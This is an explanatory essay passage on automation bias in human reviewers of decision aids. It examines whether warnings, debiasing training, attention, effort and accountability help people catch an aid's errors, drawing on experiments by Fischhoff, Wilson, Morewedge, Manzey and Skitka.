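An experiment could test this explanation by giving all reviewers the same instruction about omission and commission errors, and also giving half of them Pronin and Kugler's lesson on introspection. If the lesson removed the blind spot and those reviewers then caught more of the aid's errors, thinking the warning doesn't apply to them would be part of the problem. If they rated themselves as more susceptible but caught no more errors, the cause would probably be something else.

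## Whether knowing about a bias is enough to correct it

A reviewer who accepts that they are prone to automation bias still has to correct for it. Psychologists have studied this step with other biases since the 1970s, mostly by telling people about a bias and then testing whether they still show it. In two classic experiments, short warnings left most or all of the bias in place. Longer training has reduced bias more, particularly when it included practice and showed people their own mistakes, but the trainees were answering written questions rather than monitoring a decision aid.

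### What it takes to correct a judgment

In 1994, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke set out what a person needs in order to remove an unwanted influence from a judgment. Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996), in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*, restate the conditions. The person must:

- be aware that the influence has occurred
- want to correct it
- know its direction and its size
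- have enough control over their response to correct it.

Suppose an insurance company's software estimates from photographs that a damaged car will cost $4,000 to repair. A claims handler looks at the same photographs and settles on $4,500. Without the software, the handler would have said $6,000.

To correct an estimate, a claims handler must notice that the software's estimate influenced their own. An instruction that names the errors caused by automation bias tells handlers that people in general make them, but handlers may not apply this to themselves. Making handlers want to correct their estimates is easier. An order to verify might help, though most already want an accurate figure.

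The same instruction also indicates the direction of the bias, since over-reliance implies that the handler's estimate is too close to the software's. It doesn't indicate the size, so a handler could correct too little by adding $200 or too much by adding $3,000. If the software was right, any correction makes the estimate worse. The handler also needs the skill to price a repair, the time to do it and the authority to overrule the software, none of which a briefing can provide.

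An independent check can remove the need to know how large the bias is. The handler could ask a garage for a price and use that, however much the software had skewed their own estimate. A pilot can read an engine's temperature gauge without working out how much the fire alert has swayed them. Knowing the size of the bias matters most when no independent check is available, as when a radiologist has to interpret a faint shadow. An instruction about where to look is therefore easier for reviewers to follow than an instruction to allow for their bias.

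Wilson and Brekke also reviewed earlier experiments that warned people about a biasing influence. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *overcoming bias* (2010), they describe the results as "seemingly contradictory". In some studies, awareness removed the influence, while in others people adjusted too little. Their conditions could explain the difference, because a warning can only work for people who already meet the other conditions.

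### Fischhoff's four strategies

In his 1982 chapter *Debiasing*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff compared debiasing to destructive testing, in which engineers push a design past its limits to learn when they can trust it. Psychologists can similarly learn what sustains a bias by trying to get rid of it. Fischhoff proposed four strategies, which the table below lists in the same order as *Debiasing Through Observational Learning*. The right-hand column matches each strategy with what reviewers of automated aids have received.

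| Fischhoff's strategy | Closest equivalent for reviewers |
|---|---|
| Warn people that a bias is possible | A notice that users may come to rely on the system too much |
| Describe the direction of the bias | Skitka's instruction naming the errors |
| Give feedback on people's own judgments | Practice in Berlin, where the experimenter told trainees which faults they had missed |
| Give training with extensive coaching | None of the experiments on automation bias described so far |

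Skitka's instruction described the direction of the bias and also told students how to avoid each error. Qazi and colleagues required physicians to take a 20-hour course, which was long enough to count as extensive training, but its subject was how to use language models and judge their output.

"The aid may fail" and "you must check" don't fit anywhere in the table, because neither mentions a bias. The order to check can still be a good instruction. In a guide to debiasing, Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) build on Fischhoff's distinction between biases that come from the person and biases that come from the task. For those that come from the person, they think the best approach is some combination of training, knowledge and tools. A checking procedure is a tool, and people can use one without understanding why they need it.

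### People who "knew it all along"

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an answer, to overestimate how likely one would have been to know it. Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, measured it with general knowledge questions, one of which asked whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. People who did not know the answer gave "Chinese" an average probability of 13 percent, while people who saw that it was correct thought they would have given it 32 percent.

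Fischhoff then tried to remove the bias in an experiment with 109 volunteers. They saw 27 questions with the correct answers circled and had to respond as they would have without the circles. Some received no further instructions. Others read that their responses were extremely important and that they should give the task as much attention as they could.

A third group read about the bias itself, including its direction and an example of its size. In the example, people who knew an answer thought they would have given it a probability of 60 percent, while uninformed people gave it 50 percent. The instructions explained that people who know the right answer find it hard to imagine believing the wrong one. They advised readers to look for reasons why the wrong answer might have seemed right, and warned against correcting too much.

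Neither urging volunteers to concentrate nor having them read about the bias helped. In an earlier experiment, 68 people who had not seen the answers gave the correct ones an average probability of 53 percent. Volunteers who saw the answers without further instructions thought they would have given them 62 percent on average. The average was also 62 percent for those urged to concentrate, and 63 percent for those who read about the bias. Fischhoff let the volunteers choose their session times instead of assigning them at random, but only an unlikely coincidence would have hidden a large benefit.

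This failure is informative because the instructions covered so much of Wilson and Brekke's list. The missing item seems to have been control. Fischhoff suggests that when people learn an answer, they immediately combine it with everything else they know about the subject, without noticing, and can't easily undo this.

Whether a reviewer sees the software's output before or after examining the case could matter more than what a briefing on automation bias says. A radiologist who already knows that the software marked nothing may see a faint shadow as harmless from the start. Fischhoff's best advice was to ask, "Had I been told the opposite would I have believed it?" A radiologist could ask how the shadow would look if the software had marked it. Fischhoff acknowledged that he had no evidence that the question works.

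Hindsight bias can also weaken the briefing. A trainer who describes an accident usually reveals early that the aid was wrong, and the audience may feel that they would have noticed the error. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes underestimating how much one has to learn as a form of overconfidence. A trainer could avoid this by showing the case as the operator saw it and asking the audience to decide what to do before revealing what happened.

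General warnings did no better in *A Little Learning* (Fischhoff and Slovic, 1978), which reports eight experiments on people's confidence in their own judgments. Participants were almost uniformly overconfident, even after a warning that the tasks were difficult.

Explaining a bias to people does sometimes help them correct it. Fischhoff cites a 1975 study by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, in which people tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones and received made-up scores. The experimenters then admitted that the scores were false, but people still believed they were good or bad at the task. When the experimenters also explained why such impressions persist and how to weaken them, the false beliefs largely disappeared. A reviewer has a harder job than these participants, who knew exactly which information was false.

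### Warnings about a misleading number

Anchoring is the tendency for a person's estimate to move towards a number they have just considered, even an irrelevant one. Of the classic biases, it is probably the most similar to relying on an automated estimate, although an automated estimate is usually informative.

In their largest test of warnings, Wilson and colleagues asked 408 students how many doctors were listed in the local phone book. Most of the students first copied down an ID number of about 1,930 and said whether it was larger or smaller than the number of doctors. Students who received no ID number estimated 219 doctors on average. A group that made the comparison and gave their estimates before reading any warning averaged 745.

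Seven groups of students read a warning. One warning said only that a number in people's heads can influence their later answers. Others correctly added that a large number leads to higher estimates, and some specified that the ID number might have this effect. The groups read their warnings at different times, ranging from before they saw the ID number to after they had given an estimate, which they could then change. Every warned group still estimated significantly more doctors than the students who had received no ID number. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the warnings failed, whatever their form or timing.

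The warnings did not remove the bias, but they may have reduced it considerably. The three groups that learned the correct direction before making the comparison gave average estimates of 487, 539 and 501, or about 509 overall. The following recalculation, which is not in the article, compares them with the group that had not yet read a warning:

1. Without a warning, the ID number raised the average estimate by 526 doctors (745 minus 219).
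2. With a correct warning, it raised the average by about 290 (509 minus 219).
3. The warning therefore seems to have removed about 45 percent of the effect.

This figure is rough, since a few very high guesses can shift an average a long way, and the differences between the individual groups that received an ID number were not statistically significant. Students who read the warning after giving an estimate did lower it significantly, but not by enough to correct the bias. Under Wilson and Brekke's conditions, this is the expected result for people who know the direction of a bias but not its size. Skitka's result was similar, in that students who had heard the errors named followed a third fewer wrong directives than the control group.

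One group read a false warning that large numbers lower people's estimates. These students estimated 641 doctors, significantly more than the three groups that read the correct warning, taken together. People seem to have adjusted in whichever direction the warning implied. A briefing that gets the direction of a bias wrong could therefore do harm. If recruiters hear that their software overrates applicants, they may mark everyone down, including good applicants it underrates.

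The warnings also changed what students believed about other people more than what they believed about themselves. On a scale from 1 to 9, where 5 meant that the ID number had no effect, students who read the warning late rated its effect on others at about 6. The average rating for its effect on themselves was 5.23 and did not differ significantly between the groups. Students therefore still showed the blind spot after being warned about the number they had just written down.

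Wilson and colleagues tested motivation separately by offering 58 students a prize, dinner for two at a restaurant, for the most accurate answer. The prize did not noticeably reduce anchoring, though such a small experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Students who competed for the prize by answering the question about doctors thought the ID number had affected them less than it affected other people.

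Knowledge of the subject seemed to protect people better. In another experiment, 116 students estimated how many countries belonged to the United Nations, and the misleading number affected only those who said they knew little about the subject. The others could presumably recall an answer, so they had no need to correct for the number's influence. Wilson and colleagues did not control which students were knowledgeable, so some other difference may explain the result, but it suggests that reviewers may gain more from knowing the job well than from knowing about the bias.

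### Training with practice and feedback

The best evidence that people can learn to correct biases comes from two experiments funded by a US intelligence research agency. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared a 30-minute video with a computer game that took about an hour. The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (seeking or interpreting evidence to support what one already believes), and the tendency to explain people's behavior by their personality when the situation explains it better. The second covered the tendencies to assume that others think as one does and to judge how likely something is by how typical it seems, as well as anchoring.

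The videos defined each bias, showed actors committing it and suggested ways to avoid it, such as considering other explanations. In the games, players investigated a mystery and made decisions that tended to bring out the biases. After each level, they learned how biased their decisions had been and practised on further questions. The games also taught some rules of logic and statistics.

The researchers tested 243 people in the first experiment and 238 in the second, before and immediately after the training. Most took another test online, 8 weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second. A separate quiz measured how well they could recognize the biases and tell them apart.

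| | Video | Game |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Quiz score before and just after, out of 100 | 35, then 69 | 36, then 59 |
| Reduction in bias just after | 19% | 46% |
| Reduction in bias after 8 weeks | 20% | 35% |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Quiz score before and just after, out of 100 | 39, then 74 | 36, then 63 |
| Reduction in bias just after | 26% | 32% |
| Reduction in bias after 12 weeks | 19% | 24% |

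People who played a game ended up less biased than people who watched a video, even though the video group learned more about the biases. An organization that evaluated its training with a quiz about the biases would have chosen the video. The game's advantage in reducing bias was much clearer in the first experiment than in the second, where the difference after 12 weeks could be due to chance.

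Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test again, although the questions were different each time. Retesting doesn't explain the difference between the two kinds of training, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the video or the game.

The reason the game worked better is less clear. Morewedge and colleagues suggest personal feedback and practice, but the game also took twice as long and taught more rules. The amount of practice may not matter much. In the first experiment, half of the players completed only the first of the three levels, and their bias fell about as much as it did for people who played the whole game. Most of the benefit may have come from finding out just once how biased they had been. The Berlin students who experienced a failure of their aid also received this kind of feedback, since the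 failure showed them what they had missed.

Feedback was not necessary for every bias. The video reduced anchoring as much as the game did, and both effects were still moderately large after 12 weeks. Wilson and colleagues' warnings were much shorter and asked people not to let the number influence them, without giving them another way to reach an answer. The video taught people to consider other possible starting points. This gives them a better option than guessing how biased they are, as phoning a garage does for a claims handler. However, the anchoring test was not very reliable, and the two studies measured the bias differently.

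There is also some evidence that the training carries over to new problems. The first game taught people about three forms of confirmation bias, but the researchers tested them on six. Eight weeks later, players had improved at least as much on the forms the game had not covered as on those it had.

### A decision that nobody announced as a test

People in these experiments had good reason to suspect that each question was meant to trick them. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge tested whether training had an effect when nothing reminded people of it. According to the abstract in MindBlog's *training to reduce cognitive biases* (2019), they gave 290 graduate students a single training session on confirmation bias. The students also solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, some before the training and some after, depending on their timetable. They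 did not know that the case measured their bias.

Students who had already been trained were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution, which fitted the hypothesis suggested by the case. This is stronger evidence for workplace training than a test given straight after a lesson. However, timetables rather than random assignment determined which students had been trained, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result also covers only one decision, which the students knew they had to make.

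### From written questions to a decision aid

None of the six biases that Morewedge and colleagues studied involves relying on a machine. Confirmation bias comes closest. An operator in the Berlin simulation who receives a diagnosis of a blocked valve might open only the readings that a blocked valve would explain. Training about confirmation bias could teach the operator to look for a reading that would rule the diagnosis out, so it is reasonable to expect the training to reduce commission errors of this kind somewhat.

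There is less reason to expect a benefit for omission errors. People given a written question or a business case know they have a judgment to make. When an aid fails to report a fault, the operator has no question to answer and no judgment to correct, so Wilson and Brekke's conditions don't apply. The operator needs a habit of checking the readings while everything seems normal, which is a different skill from reasoning well about evidence.

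It may also be too easy to improve on a bias test. The questions were meant to provoke biased answers, so someone who learned to distrust their first answer would usually do better. In Skitka's baseline experiment, the directives were right 94 percent of the time, so a student who rejected every directive without checking the gauges would have been wrong about most of them.

People who learn good judgment in one task also tend not to carry it over to others. Morewedge and colleagues point out that weather forecasters are good at judging the chance of rain but are overconfident when they answer general knowledge questions. Years of finding out the next day whether it rained do not seem to give forecasters a general resistance to overconfidence. Reviewers would probably learn more from an hour of practice with the aid they will use, including some of its mistakes, than from an hour's course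 on bias in general.

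## Whether the failure lies in attention and effort rather than awareness

A reviewer can know about automation bias, accept that it applies to them, and still fail to notice that a recommendation is wrong because they did not look at the evidence against it or did not take it in. If most errors happen this way, briefings help less than expected because they change what people know, while the errors depend on where people look and how much effort they put into checking. This explanation has better evidence than the bias blind spot because researchers have recorded what people looked at just before making errors.

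### Three routes to a commission error

Suppose an aid reports a blocked valve, but a flow reading shows that the valve is open. An operator can end up accepting the wrong diagnosis in three ways:

- **Not looking.** The operator never opens the flow reading.
- **Looking without taking it in.** The operator opens the reading but does not register what it shows.
- **Discounting.** The operator sees that the valve is open but decides that the aid is more likely to be right than the reading.

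An order to verify can only help operators who don't look at the reading. Those who look without taking it in have already followed the order, and those who discount the reading need a reason to trust it more than the aid.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, divide the bias into two kinds. In weak automation bias, people follow the aid without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it. In strong automation bias, they follow the aid despite being aware of that evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak kind as negligence and the strong kind as giving the aid more authority than it deserves. An operator who opens a reading without registering it fits neither description well, because they consulted the evidence but never became aware that it contradicted the aid.

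### Opening the readings without taking them in

The life-support simulation in Berlin could separate these routes because it recorded which readings each student opened. In the first of two experiments that Manzey and colleagues reported in 2012, 42 engineering students used one of three versions of the aid, which differed in how much of the repair work they did, and another 14 worked without it. The experimenters had warned those using the aid to check every diagnosis.

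After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students accepted it. Thirteen of the 14 students working without the aid identified the same fault, so the task was not too hard for people with this training.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to refute it. They also spent no longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right. Students who rejected the diagnosis slowed down at this point, although the two groups had worked at a similar pace until then.

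Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign that the students who erred had stopped paying attention to what they opened. The timing alone can't prove it, because a student who noticed a contradiction but immediately dismissed it might not have spent longer on the readings either.

Their second experiment, the one with 88 students, therefore included a test of recall. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis. The student then had to report what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened, and how the important readings compared with each other. Reichenbach and colleagues had already published the results for the 11 students who accepted the diagnosis:

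| What the student had done | Students |
|---|---|
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Had opened them all and could report the contradiction | 1 |

The one student who knew about the contradiction could not give a clear reason for agreeing with the aid. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

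Three of the four students with faulty recall said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, when it had been much lower. The flow would have been normal if the aid had been right. The students may have remembered what they expected to see, much as airline pilots remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. But they answered after making their decision, so they might have noticed the low value and then misremembered it. Students who caught the error also had a better reason to remember the readings, which could explain some of the difference in recall.

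Five students are too few to show how common each route is. If one of the five was aware of the contradiction, the true share among people who check fully and still err could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent. The evidence that opening the right information is not enough is much stronger. Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 Berlin students who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed, so an employer who monitored clicks would have recorded them as fully compliant. In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of the medical students who opened the right drug page still made the error.

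### Seeing the contradiction and siding with the aid

Skitka's written scenarios, which presented the aid's advice and the gauge readings side by side, showed little sign of discounting. Besides the engine fire scenario, Skitka gave 69 students one in which a car's computer and gauges disagreed about whether the engine was overheating. Their average response was −0.01 on the scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer).

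The average in the engine fire scenario was also close to zero, but the most common individual scores were −0.33 and +0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer. Both groups may still have followed the more reliable source whenever there was one. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices. A student who sided with the computer in those six, and followed the more reliable source in the other 12, would score exactly +0.33.

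Jovchevski and colleagues cite other studies as evidence that people do discount what they know. In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. This made the estimate better in 29 cases and worse in 38.

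The experts had examined the samples themselves, so a failure to look does not explain these errors. But an expert who is unsure of an estimate may reasonably defer to a system that is often right. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when the system's abilities do not justify that much trust, however unsure the person feels. They imagine a loan officer who knows that an AI system learned from data with few gig workers, but still accepts its high-risk rating of an applicant with an irregular income.

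The reply is convincing for the loan officer, who knows about a specific weakness in the system, but less so for the pathologists. The split of 29 better and 38 worse estimates could easily be due to chance, and the outcomes don't show what the experts should have believed beforehand.

Jovchevski and colleagues also describe a more persuasive study, a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues. Participants studied another player's past choices, judged how likely that player was to cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent of the control group cooperated, compared with 44 percent of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from AI. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

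People sometimes override their own judgment because an AI system disagrees. This may be more common when the evidence is open to interpretation, such as another person's intentions, than when a gauge plainly contradicts the system. A warning about over-reliance seems better suited to this error than to inattention, because people who discount evidence know there is a disagreement.

### Why omission errors resist instruction

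A directive on the screen can remind a reviewer to verify it, but nothing prompts a check when the aid misses a problem. To catch the problem, the reviewer has to watch the instruments continuously, or at least check them often enough.

Skitka's errors-named group was advised to do this, with no detectable benefit, and nobody can follow that advice perfectly for long. Sharpe (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argues that the way the mind works makes perfect sustained attention impossible. Sharpe's studies of lifeguards, described in the University of Chichester's *Human attention has natural limits*, found that detection worsened significantly after 10 to 30 minutes of monitoring. Experienced lifeguards did better than novices, but their performance also declined.

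However, these limits do not explain the omission errors in Skitka's baseline experiment, because students without the aid watched the same instruments for just as long and missed very few events. Students with the aid were presumably just as capable of watching the instruments, but they watched them less when the aid seemed to be monitoring them.

It isn't clear what the students did with the attention they saved. If they had shifted it to the joystick task, they should have kept the target better aligned, but Skitka found no significant difference in tracking. They may have used some of it to read the aid's messages.

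People can also forget a task that has no prompt when they have other work to do. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students had to remember to record the carbon dioxide level every minute. During faults, students whose aid also carried out the repair procedure became more punctual as soon as they started using it. Those whose aid left them more of the work improved more slowly, and those without an aid hardly improved. Giving reviewers fewer other duties might therefore help them remember to look at the instruments.

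A lighter workload would not eliminate automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found it even when people had only one task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram.

### How skipped checks lead to more skipped checks

In the model from Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, the reviewer's personality, the working conditions and the aid's properties together affect how much attention the reviewer gives to checking. Each time skipping a check does no harm, the next check becomes easier to skip. Manzey and colleagues compare this habit to what other researchers call "learned carelessness".

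With a reliable aid, the habit of skipping checks can grow for a long time before anything interrupts it. If an aid is wrong at random on an average of one item in 200, a reviewer who skips 100 checks has about a 61 percent chance of missing no errors.

The Berlin experiments did not show much fading of a briefing's effect, although such fading is plausible. In the first, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential. They continued to open an average of 93.5 percent of the essential ones, with no significant decline over two hours. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the students had simply learned to check more efficiently.

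In the second experiment, too, checking did not decline significantly during the long sessions, and participants made no more errors at the end of them than at the end of the short ones. A decline might still appear over months, or in how carefully people read rather than how many readings they open. The idea that a briefing wears off is a reasonable prediction of the model, but these experiments did not demonstrate it.

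### When skipping a check is reasonable

Some researchers object to calling people complacent for rarely checking a reliable system. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, Moray and Inagaki (2000) write that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". They argue that an operator with several things to monitor should look less often at the ones that seldom fail. An operator who follows the best possible schedule will still miss an occasional failure, so a missed failure does not prove that the operator checked too little.

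Researchers can answer this objection by deciding in advance how much checking is appropriate and calling people complacent only if they do less. Manzey and colleagues took this approach from Moray and Inagaki and compared the readings each student opened with those needed to confirm the diagnosis. By this standard, seven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment were complacent.

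The standard specifies what a full check involves, but not whether one is worth the effort every time. In the simulation it probably was, because most checks took only two to four readings and a wrong repair meant at least another minute of controlling the system by hand. Many jobs involve slower checks and rarer errors, so an employer can't assume the same standard applies.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation, given the trade-offs involved, and compares this with how people behaved in earlier experiments. People whose automation was consistently reliable monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they improved over time. If growing complacency had caused the inefficiency, their monitoring should have become worse.

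The time that checking takes can be a reason not to check. For example, suppose software processes insurance claims and gets one in 200 wrong, and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each claim.

1. Checking 200 claims takes 400 minutes, or 6 hours and 40 minutes.
2. Those 200 claims contain one error on average.
3. The reviewer therefore spends 400 minutes for each error found, assuming that a check always reveals the error.
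4. If a check reveals the error only half the time, the reviewer spends 800 minutes for each error found.

Checking every claim makes sense only if the harm from an average error outweighs the work of checking. Catching a wrong payment of $20 would not justify 400 minutes of work, but catching a wrong refusal to pay for urgent surgery would.

A warning about automation bias doesn't change the software's error rate of one in 200 claims, the two minutes a check takes, or the harm each error does. It could help reviewers who think the software is almost never wrong, but Skitka's students already thought their aid was less reliable than it was.

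Changing the work can have a much larger effect. If a better display cut each check to 30 seconds, the reviewer would spend 100 minutes per error found. If half of all errors occurred in an identifiable tenth of the claims, the reviewer could check those 20 claims in 40 minutes and find half an error on average, or 80 minutes per error.

The reviewer and the employer may also disagree about how much checking is reasonable, because the reviewer does the checking while the customer or the employer usually suffers from the errors. If the daily quota is 200 claims, checking them all fully takes most of an eight-hour shift and leaves little time for other work. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload should not count as automation bias, because the reviewer had no practical access to the contradicting evidence. Warning such a reviewer would mostly shift the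 blame onto them.

Some evidence suggests that people check less thoroughly when checking takes more effort, even when they have all received the same warning. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students completed 97.6 percent of the necessary steps when a check required only two readings, but 91.1 percent for the hardest checks, which also required them to adjust the system and observe the result. Students with the most automated aid accounted for much of the drop, usually because they opened the readings but skipped the adjustments.

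The effort of checking doesn't explain every error. Skitka's students could see their gauges at a glance, and their aid failed on 12 of 100 events, often enough to make checking worthwhile. Eleven of the Berlin students accepted the wrong diagnosis even though they had opened every necessary reading. They may have kept opening readings mainly because the experimenters had told them to.

### Making people justify their accuracy

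If effort is the problem, people should make fewer errors when they have a stronger reason to be accurate, even if nobody tells them about automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in an experiment with 181 students, published in 2000. Students who expected to have to justify the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission errors and fewer commission errors. The reduction in omission errors is especially notable because naming the errors had not detectably reduced them.

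Skitka and colleagues also asked students whether they thought computers made better decisions than people. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, this belief was only weakly related to commission errors. It had strongly predicted them in earlier work where all the relevant information was easy to see. Skitka's team concluded that beliefs about computers matter less, and attention and effort matter more, when people have to search for the contradicting information.

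However, the students may have done better because they had a clear priority, rather than because they expected to justify themselves. They had several things to do at once, and being told they would have to justify their accuracy also showed them which part of the job mattered most. That alone might have led them to put more effort into checking. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling all participants that accuracy is the priority but requiring only half of them to justify their decisions afterwards.

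Both readings imply that the students could have caught more errors without learning anything about automation bias. They also fit with Fischhoff's finding that urging people to concentrate did not reduce hindsight bias, because a student in a flight simulator can check the gauges more often by trying harder, while Fischhoff's volunteers could not put an answer out of their minds that way.

The difference between the readings matters to employers because setting a clear priority is easy, while asking reviewers to justify their decisions takes up supervisors' time. Accountability also may not work on professionals. It had no significant effect when Mosier and colleagues imposed it on airline pilots, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for their mistakes. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people who read that they would have to explain their reasoning did not check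 significantly more than the control group.

Accountability can even encourage people to follow an aid if agreeing with it is easier to defend. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about software that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. Many did not consider the software particularly reliable, but they preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. An employer who asks reviewers to justify only the decisions that overrule an aid would create the same incentive. Reviewers would have more reason to check the aid's output if they also had to explain some of the decisions in which they agreed with it.
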